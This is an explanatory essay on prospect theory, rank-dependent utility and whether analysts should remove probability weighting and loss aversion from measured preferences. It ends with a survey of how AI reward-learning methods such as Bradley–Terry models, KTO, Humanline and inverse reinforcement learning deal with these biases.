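In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout (2016) gave 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students 100 choices between lotteries and paid each student for one of those choices. In some questions, students received money first and then chose between lotteries with possible losses. Prospect theory predicts that people will react to the losses, but most students behaved as if they considered only the amount they would take home. Rank-dependent utility described the choices best, both for the whole sample and for most individuals. Prospect theory did somewhat better when students had earned the money they could lose.

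This appears to contradict Bernheim and Sprenger, but Harrison and Swarthout compared theories by fitting particular formulas to choices, and Bernheim and Sprenger warn that a wrong formula for utility can make weights look rank-dependent when they are not. The disagreement hardly matters for the trade-off method, because the steps are equal in utility under either theory, but it matters more for the 2001 corrections. If people don't see a loss in a question, correcting for loss aversion makes the utilities too low. Still, how people react to losing part of a gift from an experimenter may be a poor guide to how they feel about losing their health.

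Andreoni and Sprenger attribute most departures from expected utility to the way people value certainty. In their experiment, expected utility failed mainly at probabilities near 1, and 38 percent of the students valued a sure amount more than a lottery that paid at least that amount and possibly more. These students were also the ones whose certainty equivalents seemed to show an inverse-S weighting function. Andreoni and Sprenger prefer a model in which people use one utility function for sure outcomes and another for risky ones. Both options in a trade-off question are risky, so under this model the method correctly measures the utility function for risk, but it can't measure how much extra the person would pay for certainty.

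Some of the apparent probability weighting may be noise. Wilcox (2016), in *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents*, shows that if people follow expected utility but their utility curve varies randomly from one question to the next, their average certainty equivalents can look as if they came from rank-dependent weights. A similar dispute concerns the common ratio effect, in which, for example, most people preferred a 90 percent chance of $3,000 to a 45 percent chance of $6,000 but switched when both probabilities were tiny. McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) argue that random variation biases tests based on such choices. When they asked people to value the lotteries instead of choosing between them, they found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that the valuation tests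 are also biased, and propose a stricter test based on choices.

If people turn out not to distort probabilities, the trade-off method is still valid but unnecessary. Random variation in the utility curve is a bigger problem, because the method compares one answer with the next, and this comparison is exact only if the same curve produced both answers.

In 2024 the economist Ryan Oprea raised a more fundamental challenge. He asked people to value lotteries and riskless counterparts, which were described in the same way but paid the lottery's average for certain. The only sensible value for a counterpart is that average, yet people overvalued and undervalued the counterparts in much the same pattern as the lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth. In 2025 critics pointed out that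 about three quarters of the participants had made mistakes on questions testing whether they understood the instructions. Among those who had made none, the pattern was largely confined to the real lotteries. Comments and replies have continued into 2026.

If Oprea is right, the weights that the trade-off method cancels are partly calculation errors, and they still cancel if they stay constant. Using the same form for every question in a sequence helps keep them constant. But Wakker and Deneffe's participants found trade-off questions harder than certainty equivalence questions, at least at first. People who can't work out an answer may use a rule of thumb, and the measured curve then reflects how they handle numbers instead of what they value.

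### What breaks the equal steps

The method fails if the balance between the two events changes partway through a sequence. The table shows how this would affect Ana, who normally follows expected utility:

| | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | True utility of x₁ | True utility of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $100 | $144 | $196 | $256 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Loss on tails always counts 2.25 times | $100 | $210 | $361 | $552 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
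| Loss on tails counts 2.25 times from the second question on | $100 | $144 | $272 | $441 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Weight of heads falls from 0.50 to 0.45 to 0.40 | $100 | $144 | $209 | $304 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

The analyst always records utilities of 0.33 and 0.67. In the second row, Ana compares the two coin tosses event by event and sees the drop from $25 to $9 on tails as a loss. She wants more on heads to make up for it, but the loss is the same in every question, so the steps remain equal. They also remain equal if she takes the latest amount on heads as her reference point each time, because the reference point moves in the same way in every question and λ enters every equation in the same place.

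In the third row, Ana sees only gains in the first question. After that, she treats the amount on heads as what she should get and sees anything less as a loss, so her first step is less than half as long in utility as the other two. An analyst could reduce this risk with a few practice questions, so that people settle into one way of looking at the lotteries before the sequence begins.

In the last row, Ana becomes more pessimistic as the stakes rise. Her answers grow by about 45 percent each time, as if her utility were logarithmic, although it is still the square root. Using gauge outcomes above the sequence could reveal the problem, because the measured amounts would then be the worse outcomes, and growing pessimism would shorten the steps instead of lengthening them. Replacing $9 and $25 with another pair below the sequence would not reveal it, because the weight would change in the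 same way again.

In the informal experiment that Köbberling and Wakker describe, this comparison showed no significant difference between the two sequences. This is evidence against a strong effect of stakes over the range they used, but a small informal test could easily miss a drift as gradual as Ana's. However, in a 2014 study by Abdellaoui and Emmanuel Kemel, included in Wakker's appendix, people weighted probabilities differently for waiting time than for money. Such a difference would not affect a sequence that measures only time or only money, but it would matter if an analyst used probability weights from one kind of outcome to correct answers about another, as the 2001 corrections do.

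## Should probability weighting and loss aversion be removed at all?

Both remedies allow for probability weighting and loss aversion when measuring utilities, which is fairly uncontroversial because the utilities would otherwise be wrong. The final calculation leaves them out, and this is more contentious because the analyst may recommend a gamble that the person would refuse.

### The case for expected utility

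Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe how Savage came to reject his first answers to Allais's pair of choices. Savage imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decided the prizes:

| Ticket drawn | 1 | 2–11 | 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
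| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Like many people, Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 but Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under Gambles 1 and 2, and the same under Gambles 3 and 4, so he decided these tickets should not affect either choice. On the other tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Savage found that he would not give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

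Branch independence is the principle that shared outcomes should not affect a choice. Together with conditions such as transitivity, it leads to expected utility, and many people trust these conditions more than their first reaction to a particular lottery. Wakker and Deneffe knew of the objections to expected utility by Allais and Machina, but in 1996 they kept it as the standard, partly because they judged that no rival theory was ready for use in giving advice.

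Savage's reasoning supports consistency, but it doesn't necessarily support the corrections. Suppose $0 has a utility of 0 and $2,500,000 has a utility of 1. Someone with the median weights from 1992 will make Allais's choices if the utility of $500,000 is between 0.68 and 0.95. An analyst who removes the weighting will recommend Gambles 1 and 3 if that utility is above 0.91, and Gambles 2 and 4 if it is lower. Over most of that range, the analyst would recommend the opposite of what Savage chose on reflection. Infante and colleagues point out that Savage could have resolved the conflict the other way and been just as consistent.

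### Do people revise their choices?

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave people a financial incentive to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider if their choices conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed. Many wanted to follow the axioms and changed their choices to fit. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, also showed people their inconsistent choices and let them reconsider. On average, they revised their answers toward expected utility.

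Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's 2022 design favored the axioms. That design presented the axioms alongside deliberately implausible rules, and only people who had endorsed an axiom and then violated it could revise. Herweg and colleagues dropped the implausible rules, let everyone revise everything, and chose lotteries that gave people a reason to violate the axioms.

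In one question, option A offers a 20 percent chance of €30 and a 42 percent chance of €9. Option B offers the same chance of €30 but only a 38 percent chance of €9, so A is plainly better. But the same random number determines both payoffs, and for a fifth of the possible numbers A pays nothing while B pays €30. Someone who expects to regret missing the €30 might choose B.

Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person later changed the choices to fit the axiom and endorsed it. They called it intentional if the person kept the choices and did not endorse the axiom. About 70 percent of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. Of the roughly half of participants they could classify, 24 percent never violated an axiom, 24 percent did so only by mistake, and 52 percent intentionally violated at least one.

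These percentages don't measure how many people would defend probability weighting. The experiment tested four axioms, and rank-dependent utility violates only branch independence. Someone who deliberately violates transitivity to avoid regret rejects rank-dependent utility as well as expected utility. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for branch independence alone, but those violations may also have come from regret, since the researchers chose lotteries likely to provoke it.

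Other results are also mixed. According to Herweg and colleagues, people's choices usually become more consistent with expected utility when they see the same options again. But in recent experiments by Humphrey and Kruse, participants often stood by their violations when confronted with arguments about their own choices. The earlier experiments with written arguments had found no overall shift towards expected utility either. An analyst can't assume that a violation is a mistake the person would want corrected. Even when people do revise their choices, the new ones may not match those the correction formulas imply.

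### Caring about the spread of outcomes

Allais thought a reasonable person could make the choices Savage came to regret. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory under which such choices can be rational. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, she compares two people who prefer $50 for sure to an even chance of $100. One needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. The other values the second $50 as much as the first but would rather be certain of getting something.

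Buchak's theory separates the two cases by adding a risk function r, which describes how much a chance of doing better counts for the person. If x₁ is the worse outcome and x₂ the better one, with probability p, the value of the gamble is

u(x₁) + r(p)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)].

Suppose someone's utility is linear in money and r(p) = p². An even chance of $100 or nothing is then worth 0.5² × $100, or $25. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility.

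The formula is the same as in rank-dependent utility, with r in place of w, so an analyst who accepts Buchak's theory can still measure utility with the trade-off method. Wakker and Deneffe would then combine the utilities with unweighted probabilities, while Buchak would keep r because it reflects how the person has chosen to pursue their goals. Two people may want the same things equally and agree on the probabilities, yet one may put more emphasis on avoiding the worst outcome. Buchak sees no reason for rationality to require both to maximize expected utility.

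Buchak supports this with a result by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich or poor they were. If they maximize expected utility and their utility curve never bends upward, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so the curvature of utility can't fully explain why people refuse small gambles. A defender of expected utility can accept this and reply that refusing the small gamble is a mistake.

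People who weight probabilities choose as if they held false beliefs, but this doesn't show that they hold them. Someone with the 1992 median weights gives a 1 percent chance of a gain a weight of nearly 6 percent. If the experimenter tells them the chance is 1 percent and then asks what it is, they will presumably still say 1 percent. Infante and colleagues use this point against the 2001 corrections.

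When nobody has stated the probability, the person may be wrong about it. A patient who thinks an operation fails one time in five, when it fails one time in twenty, has a mistaken belief that Buchak would want to correct too. The analyst can measure this belief separately from the patient's attitude to risk. Suppose the patient values a bet that pays $100 if the operation succeeds the same as an 80 percent chance of $100. The prizes are the same, so any weighting affects both bets equally, and the patient must believe the operation has an 80 percent chance of success.

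Someone can still believe the correct probabilities without the weighting being a considered attitude. Some people may treat 30 and 40 percent alike because the numbers feel similar, and Oprea's experiment suggests that part of the usual pattern arises because people find it hard to work out what a lottery is worth. If the weighting is a considered attitude, the person should be willing to defend it after seeing what it implies, and it should not disappear when the analyst writes "1 in 10" instead of "10 percent". The 1992 medians don't separate people who would pass these tests from people who would not.

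Thoma argues that the corrections are unjustified even if expected utility is the right standard. An expected-utility maximizer can be as cautious as they like, as long as their choices are consistent. Applying the corrections means trying to measure how much a person values each outcome and then requiring them to maximize the average of that value. Thoma argues that this imposes neutrality towards risk, which the axioms of expected utility do not require. The same objection applies to advice based on trade-off utilities. Answering it requires a separate argument that a rational person should maximize average value.

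### Is loss aversion a mistake?

Loss aversion is harder to defend than probability weighting when it depends only on how someone describes the options. Infante and colleagues discuss an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and could then sell it for the same sums. The choosers valued the mug at a median of $3.12 and the sellers at $7.12, although everyone would leave with either the mug or the money.

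It is hard to see why being given the mug first should more than double its value. But the experiment doesn't show whether the choosers' $3.12 is too low or the sellers' $7.12 is too high. An analyst who removes loss aversion accepts the valuation of the choosers, who saw both the mug and the money as gains. Buchak's theory does not justify the sellers' higher valuation either, because it has no reference point.

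However, some apparent loss aversion may be an accurate forecast of how bad a loss would feel. Someone who goes blind after choosing a risky operation may be more unhappy than someone who goes blind for another reason. This extra unhappiness is part of the outcome, so even an expected-utility calculation should include it. The analyst would have to ask about "blindness after an operation I chose" rather than "blindness". Researchers could check the forecast against the experience of patients whose operations failed.

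In a health survey about impaired vision, a patient with the condition could actually lose their remaining sight, while a healthy respondent only imagines that loss. Loss aversion in the healthy respondent's answer is therefore more likely to come from the wording of the question.

### A patient who would refuse treatment

Li, Li and Wakker (2013), in *If nudge cannot be applied*, imagine a patient with impaired vision who is temporarily unconscious. The only treatment must start immediately. It restores perfect vision with probability 0.90 and otherwise causes complete blindness. In an earlier standard gamble with the same outcomes, the patient required at least a 0.91 probability of perfect vision, and so would narrowly refuse the treatment.

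Suppose the patient has the 1992 median weights and loss aversion, and took impaired vision as the reference point. If blindness has a utility of 0 and perfect vision a utility of 1, the 2001 formula gives impaired vision a utility of 0.67. What the treatment is worth depends on which of the patient's attitudes the doctor keeps:

| Kept in the advice | Value of treatment | Value of impaired vision | Advice |
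|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.90 | 0.67 | Treat |
| Loss aversion only | 0.82 | 0.67 | Treat |
| Probability weighting only | 0.71 | 0.67 | Treat |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.67 | Don't treat |

A doctor who follows Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker removes both probability weighting and loss aversion, and recommends the treatment. A doctor who follows Buchak keeps the weighting if it is the patient's considered attitude, but still recommends the treatment, by a narrow margin. If the patient had not seen blindness as a loss, and the answer of 0.91 reflected only weighting, impaired vision would have a utility of 0.73 and the treatment a value of 0.71. Buchak's theory would then support the refusal, while expected utility would still favor treatment. The doctor can't tell from the answer alone which description fits the patient.

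Expected disappointment alone seems too small to justify the refusal. With a utility of 0.67 for impaired vision, the extra unhappiness after a failed operation would have to exceed 2.3 times the difference in utility between blindness and perfect vision.

Thoma's argument favors deferring to the patient. The refusal violates no axiom by itself, because an expected-utility maximizer who gives impaired vision a utility of 0.91 would also refuse. Infante and colleagues would not call the patient's answer an error either. They suggest that people may want those who act for them to respect their choices even when those choices depend on context.

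Li and colleagues reply that the doctor can't avoid making a decision, since withholding the treatment is also a choice. They add information about 10,000 similar patients, whose answers average 0.91 in the standard gamble but 0.85 with certainty equivalents. If the doctor knows only these averages, treatment looks better, because treating would be a mistake of 0.01 if 0.91 is right, while not treating would be a mistake of 0.05 if 0.85 is right. This argument assumes transitivity and that a higher chance of the better outcome is better, but it doesn't assume expected utility.

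If the doctor also knows that this patient answered 0.91, Li and colleagues expect readers to disagree about what to do. They expect most readers to respect the patient's answer if it is all the doctor knows. Yet this patient is probably subject to the same inconsistency as the others, whether or not the doctor has seen the evidence for it. Li and colleagues criticize analysts who trust an answer just because their own data don't contradict it.

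### Is there a rational self to recover?

Infante and colleagues use the term "preference purification" for attempts to work out what people would choose if they made no errors. They include the 2001 corrections, and argue that all such attempts treat people as if a perfectly rational agent were trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have found no such agent, and prospect theory explains choices without requiring one or assuming consistent underlying preferences.

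Infante and colleagues argue that removing errors need not make choices consistent. They imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. If Joe had perfect information, memory, reasoning and self-control, he would know exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But if nothing determines how he should weigh health against enjoyment, he could still choose whichever is displayed more prominently without making an error.

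The philosopher Daniel Hausman denies that purification requires an inner agent. He argues that if Joe generally cares about his health and regrets eating cake, we can infer that fruit is better for him. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, reply that regret also depends on context. Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Hausman's defense doesn't extend to the 2001 corrections, which he rejects as "question-begging".

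Another reply is that the corrected preferences could be those the person would have if they were rational, given what they care about, even if they don't have them already. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, finds this more plausible than an inner agent but objects that even if rationality requires precise and consistent preferences, it may not determine which ones. Until the person settles on some, there may be no fact about which option is better for them.

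Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker call "the very existence of true underlying preferences" controversial, but they defend the corrections as the best they can offer when someone has to decide from quick and imperfect data. Infante and colleagues accept a modest version of this defense, in which a doctor uses the corrections to fit a patient's inconsistent answers into an expected-utility model without claiming to have found the patient's true preferences. But a single answer of 0.91 already fits expected utility, so the doctor would need evidence that people like this patient give conflicting answers to other questions before replacing it with 0.67.

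Thoma suggests that welfare economists could accept incomplete rankings instead of forcing a precise answer. For the patient with impaired vision, the doctor could treat every utility from 0.67 to 0.91 as possible. A treatment with a 95 percent chance of success would then be better than no treatment, and one with a 60 percent chance would be worse. At 90 percent, the patient's answer would not settle whether treatment is better than no treatment.

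## What do reward learners do about these biases now?

Some AI systems, called reward learners, also infer what people value from their choices. They fit a numerical reward function to human judgements and then act to score well on it. Developers train language models and robots this way. Most reward learners do not account for probability weighting or loss aversion. Probability weighting does not affect the usual kind of question, because people compare two finished responses rather than two lotteries. The biases matter more when people judge options with uncertain outcomes.

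### Rewards from comparisons

A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The learner usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that the rater prefers response A to response B is

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and r is the reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. Training adjusts r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this is a binary logit model, which economists also use to analyse choices.

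The size of a reward difference therefore comes from how consistently people choose, without anyone having to state or judge a probability. If raters prefer A to B 73 percent of the time and B to C 73 percent of the time, A is 2 units better than C, and raters should prefer A to C 88 percent of the time.

Consistency is only an indirect measure of value, though. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the economic version of the formula, in which the random part of a choice stands for things the person considers but the analyst can't see. If these vary more for some pairs of responses than for others, the same 73 percent can reflect different gaps in value. Pooling raters causes a similar problem, because the 73 percent could come from raters who all waver or from a group in which 73 out of 100 always prefer A. Loss aversion could also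 exaggerate some differences if raters treat a response that falls short of their expectations as a loss.

### When the outcomes are uncertain

Suppose Ben compares two routes for a delivery robot. One takes a minute longer than usual, and the other takes the usual time but has a 5 percent chance of a collision with a pedestrian. He chooses each equally often. A learner that assumes expected utility concludes that a collision is as bad as a delay of 20 minutes, because 0.05 × 20 = 1. But if Ben sees both the delay and the collision as losses, he gives the 5 percent chance a weight of 0.11, so a collision is only as bad to him as a delay of 9 minutes.

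The figure of 20 minutes reproduces Ben's choices only when the chance of a collision is 5 percent. To avoid a 50 percent chance, Ben would accept a delay of about 4 minutes, while the robot would accept 10. To avoid a 1 percent chance, Ben would accept 21 seconds and the robot only 12. The learned reward therefore predicts Ben's choices poorly, and it is also a poor measure of what he values.

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* with a simulated robot that moves among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. The robot has seven possible actions, such as going forward, slowing down or turning left. They ran the simulation 50 times for each action in each scene, so each action amounts to a lottery over 50 equally likely outcomes. They described each run by five features, and the true reward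 was a weighted sum of them: the smallest distance to a pedestrian (weight 0.10), how far the robot made pedestrians deviate (−0.20), its progress towards the goal (0.30), the smoothness of its path (0.05) and the number of collisions (−0.25).

Computer programs, which Tung and colleagues call teachers, took the place of human raters and chose between pairs of actions. One teacher followed expected utility. Another used Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, and a third had stronger biases, with a λ of 3 instead of 2.25. If one run in 50 ends in a loss worse than every other outcome, its probability is 2 percent, but the second teacher gives it a weight of about 8 percent and the third about 14 percent. (These weights come from a formula by Prelec rather than the 1992 one, so the second teacher only approximates the students of 1992.)

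Tung and colleagues then used the Bradley–Terry formula to train two learners on the teachers' choices. The expected-utility learner estimated only the weights of the five features, while the prospect-theory learner also estimated the prospect-theory parameters. They measured each learner's regret in new scenes, which is the difference in value between the action the teacher's own model would choose and the action the learned model chooses.

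The expected-utility learner had lower regret when the teacher followed expected utility. The prospect-theory learner's extra parameters were unnecessary there and can make learning less efficient. With both prospect-theory teachers, the prospect-theory learner did substantially better, and its regret fell steadily as it received more comparisons.

These results show that the wrong assumption can make a reward learner perform worse, but the test favored the prospect-theory learner in two ways. That learner used the same type of formula as the biased teachers, whereas real people may not fit any formula as closely. The expected-utility learner also treated value as linear in the five features, so it had no utility curve to represent caution. We therefore can't tell how much of the advantage came from modelling probability weighting and how much from modelling loss aversion or curvature.

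The regret measure also compares the learner's choice with the teacher's biased choice, so low regret shows that the learner predicts what the teacher would do. Tung and colleagues suggest that their learner can separate the reward from the attitude to risk, but they don't report how close the estimated feature weights came to the true ones. They didn't test the learner with people and leave that to future work. A human rater would also need some way to take in 50 possible outcomes for each action.

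### Prospect theory in the training objective

Two methods for training language models use prospect theory in a different way. The first is KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed as an alternative to learning from pairs of responses. It needs only single responses, each labelled good or bad.

In KTO, the "outcome" is a change in the model itself. Let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to give a response now than before this stage of training. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the responses that the model now gives. A good response has the value

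v = λ_D·σ(β·(r − z₀))

and a bad one has the value

v = λ_U·σ(β·(z₀ − r)).

Training increases these values, so it makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. The setting β controls how quickly the curve flattens away from the reference point.

KTO takes the reference point from prospect theory, along with a curve that flattens for both large gains and large losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the 1992 power function with the logistic function σ because the power function made training numerically unstable. They replaced the loss aversion coefficient with two settings, λ_D for good responses and λ_U for bad ones. Both are 1 by default, so the standard version has no loss aversion. They left out probability weighting, arguing that people don't see the full range of responses a model might give.

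KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of responses, in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, it scored 53.5 on a set of mathematics problems, against 40.0 for DPO. When Ethayarajh and colleagues copied human loss aversion more closely, by making bad responses count twice as much as good ones, the mathematics score fell to 47.0 and the score on a test of general reasoning fell from 52.6 to 30.5. Making good responses count twice as much also lowered both scores, to 43.0 and 45.3. The best settings for training a model therefore need not match the parameters that describe people.

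Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, restore probability weighting. They argue that people misjudge how likely a model is to produce a given response, and in particular overestimate the chance of extreme ones. Measuring these misjudgments over so many possible responses seemed impractical, so they assumed the weighting function has the same shape as it does for money.

Liu and colleagues' method makes two changes to an existing one such as DPO or KTO. The first limits how strongly any single token (a word or part of a word) can affect training. It divides the token's probability under the current model by its probability under a reference model and keeps the ratio between 0.22 and 4.48. They derive limits of this kind as a special case of a procedure that imitates the 1992 weighting function by randomly ignoring some tokens. The second change regularly replaces the reference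 model with a recent version of the model being trained.

With these changes, models trained on responses collected in advance performed as well as models that kept generating new responses during training. Without the changes, the models that generated new responses had won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as the others when judged against a leading model. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, but closing the gap completely also required the limits.

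This success is weak evidence that the method captures how people perceive probabilities, because the method also worked on mathematics problems with checkable answers, where human perception doesn't affect the score. Liu and colleagues suggest that perception may still matter there because the model reasons in human language. But they did not measure any rater's probability weights, and they acknowledge that prospect theory may not carry over from money to text.

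Neither method tries to do what Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker did in 2001:

| | KTO | Humanline | 2001 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference point | The model's average response | Depends on the method it modifies | The sure outcome, in probability equivalence |
| Loss aversion | Optional, off by default | Depends on the method it modifies | λ = 2.25 |
| Probability weighting | None | 1992 shape, imitated by limits on each token | 1992 medians |
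| Purpose | Produce responses that people with these biases value | Same as KTO | Remove the biases to recover utility |

The difference in purpose would matter in decisions about real risks. For example, the patient with impaired vision would narrowly refuse the treatment. A system that maximised the patient's prospect-theory value would withhold it, while one that used the corrections would recommend it. KTO does neither, because its gains and losses are changes in the probability of a response, not effects on anyone's health.

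### When reward and bias fit equally well

To remove a bias, a learner has to distinguish it from the reward, and behavior alone doesn't provide enough information to do that. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behavior, including all biases. Suppose someone always takes the stairs. They might like the stairs and choose well, prefer the elevator and always choose the worse option, or take the stairs out of habit, whatever they prefer. If suitably extended, all three combinations of planner and reward predict the same behavior in every situation.

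A learner can't separate a person's reward from their biases by choosing the simplest description of their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that describing someone as pursuing a reward is about as complex as describing them as working against the opposite reward, and that describing them as acting purely from habit is simpler than any realistic account of human biases. The learner therefore needs assumptions about people that it can't get from observing them.

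Prospect theory supplies some of these assumptions, for example that people prefer better outcomes and apply the same weighting function from one question to the next. A reward learner can then separate the reward from the biases if it has suitable data, but many kinds of data aren't enough.

Comparisons of sure outcomes reveal nothing about probability weighting. Lotteries that pay a single prize or nothing do depend on it, but they leave it mixed up with the curvature of utility. If utility is a power function with exponent α, the certainty equivalent of (X, p; 0) is

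X·w(p)^(1/α).

Doubling α and squaring every weight leaves this amount unchanged. Ben, with an exponent of 0.5 and a weight of 0.42, values an even chance of $400 at $71. Someone with linear utility and a weight of about 0.18, which is 0.42 squared, gives the same answer. If the other weights are squared too, no question of this form can distinguish the two people, whatever the prize or the probability.

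Adding a second prize can distinguish Ben from the person with linear utility. Ben values a coin toss between $400 and $71 at $177, while the other person values it at $129. A learner that assumes the 1992 weighting formula could tell them apart without the second prize, because squared weights generally don't fit that formula. But its answer would depend on the formula being right, and Lipman and colleagues found in 2019 that correcting with the standard formulas left much of the gap between health utilities.

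Choices in which every outcome is a loss can't reveal loss aversion, as *Diminished Value Discrimination in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* notes. In a reward learner, λ can then hide in the randomness of people's choices. The model used by Tung and colleagues is

P(A ≻ B) = σ(β·[V(A) − V(B)]),

where V is the value of an action and β shows how consistently the rater chooses. If all outcomes are losses, λ multiplies both values, so the choices depend only on the product β·λ. A rater with a λ of 2.25 and a β of 1 chooses exactly as often in each direction as one with a λ of 1 and a β of 2.25.

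The reference point is a further difficulty, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt can turn losses into gains without changing any Bradley–Terry probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a version of this for KTO, showing that two reward functions can imply the same preferences and the same best model but give the responses different prospect-theory values. Bradley–Terry comparisons alone can't determine which reward function is correct.

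### Noisy answers

Even data that could separate the biases in principle may not do so when people answer inconsistently. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, simulated certainty equivalents for 50 lotteries, with random errors. Half of the simulations used expected utility with a curved utility function, and the other half used a theory with linear utility and distorted probabilities. Both theories had two adjustable parameters. Cueva then checked how often standard statistical methods identified the theory that had generated the answers.

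The standard methods picked the right theory more than 99 percent of the time when the simulated people distorted probabilities. When the people followed expected utility, two common methods that penalise a theory for its number of parameters were right only 48 percent of the time, and cross-validation, which tests a theory on answers that were not used to fit it, was right 68 percent of the time. The weighting theory is more flexible and often fitted the random errors better than the true theory did. A reward learner that chose its model by fit could therefore find probability weighting in people who have none. Cueva's method, which penalises a theory for the range of data it could fit, was right 99 percent of the time in both cases.

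A learner that needs to estimate both the curvature of utility and the probability weighting function should also ask questions whose payoffs and probabilities vary widely. Curvature hardly affects the answers if the payoffs vary little, and the weighting function hardly affects them if the probabilities vary little.

The loss aversion coefficient, λ, is especially hard to estimate. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* describes simulations by Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers in which λ was hard to recover even though prospect theory generated the data. A higher λ and a different curve for losses can have similar effects on choices. *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains* reports that when people were asked to accept or reject gambles, estimates of λ were strongly correlated with estimates of a general tendency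 to accept or reject. Someone who dislikes gambling of any kind can therefore look loss averse. Asking people to choose between two gambles should reduce this problem, because they can't decline both.

Joint estimation can still be useful if the questions are varied enough. *Toward Generalizable Estimation of Behavioral Models with Parameter Dependencies* describes a study by Glöckner and Pachur of 66 people and 138 choices between lotteries. Prospect-theory parameters estimated for each person predicted further choices better than expected utility did. But the outcomes in such studies are known sums of money. A reward learner must also infer what people value in the outcomes, so it needs more data.

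### Learning from what people do

Some reward learners use inverse reinforcement learning, which observes a person's sequence of actions, instead of asking for comparisons, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Many reward functions can explain the same behavior, which Rawat and Rust describe as a basic problem for the whole field. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that researchers will never realistically eliminate this ambiguity, or errors in their models of behavior, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

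Researchers have tried to include risk attitudes in reward learning since at least 2017. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used a value function with a reference point and loss aversion. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) proposed a way to estimate people's rewards, depth of reasoning and prospect-theory parameters together.

Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, used a separate utility function to represent a person's attitude to risk. Their model assumes that a person collects rewards over several steps and maximises the expected utility of the total. A person who has earned nothing so far may therefore prefer a sure €50 to a gamble on €150 or nothing, but choose the gamble after earning €1,000. Most earlier models ignored what people had already earned. When Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members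 of their lab what they would do in a small decision problem, 10 gave answers that depended on their earnings so far.

Lazzati and Metelli assume that the learner already knows the reward and has to find only the utility function. Even then, many utility functions fit the person's behavior in a single environment, and these can lead to different predictions elsewhere. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a learner could identify the function exactly if it saw the person's best choices in every possible environment. Learning the reward and the utility function together remains an open problem. Their model also uses the true probabilities, so Ben's probability weighting would distort a utility curve learned from his behavior, just as it distorted the one from his certainty equivalents.

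*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw, 2021) shows that preferences are easier to identify from decisions made under greater uncertainty. A doctor who knows whether a patient is ill reveals little about how bad each kind of mistake would be. But if a doctor starts treatment once the chance of illness reaches 20 percent, a learner that assumes expected utility can infer that missing an illness is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient. That estimate is too high if the doctor sees both mistakes as losses and has the 1992 median probability weights, because the ratio is then only 2.6.

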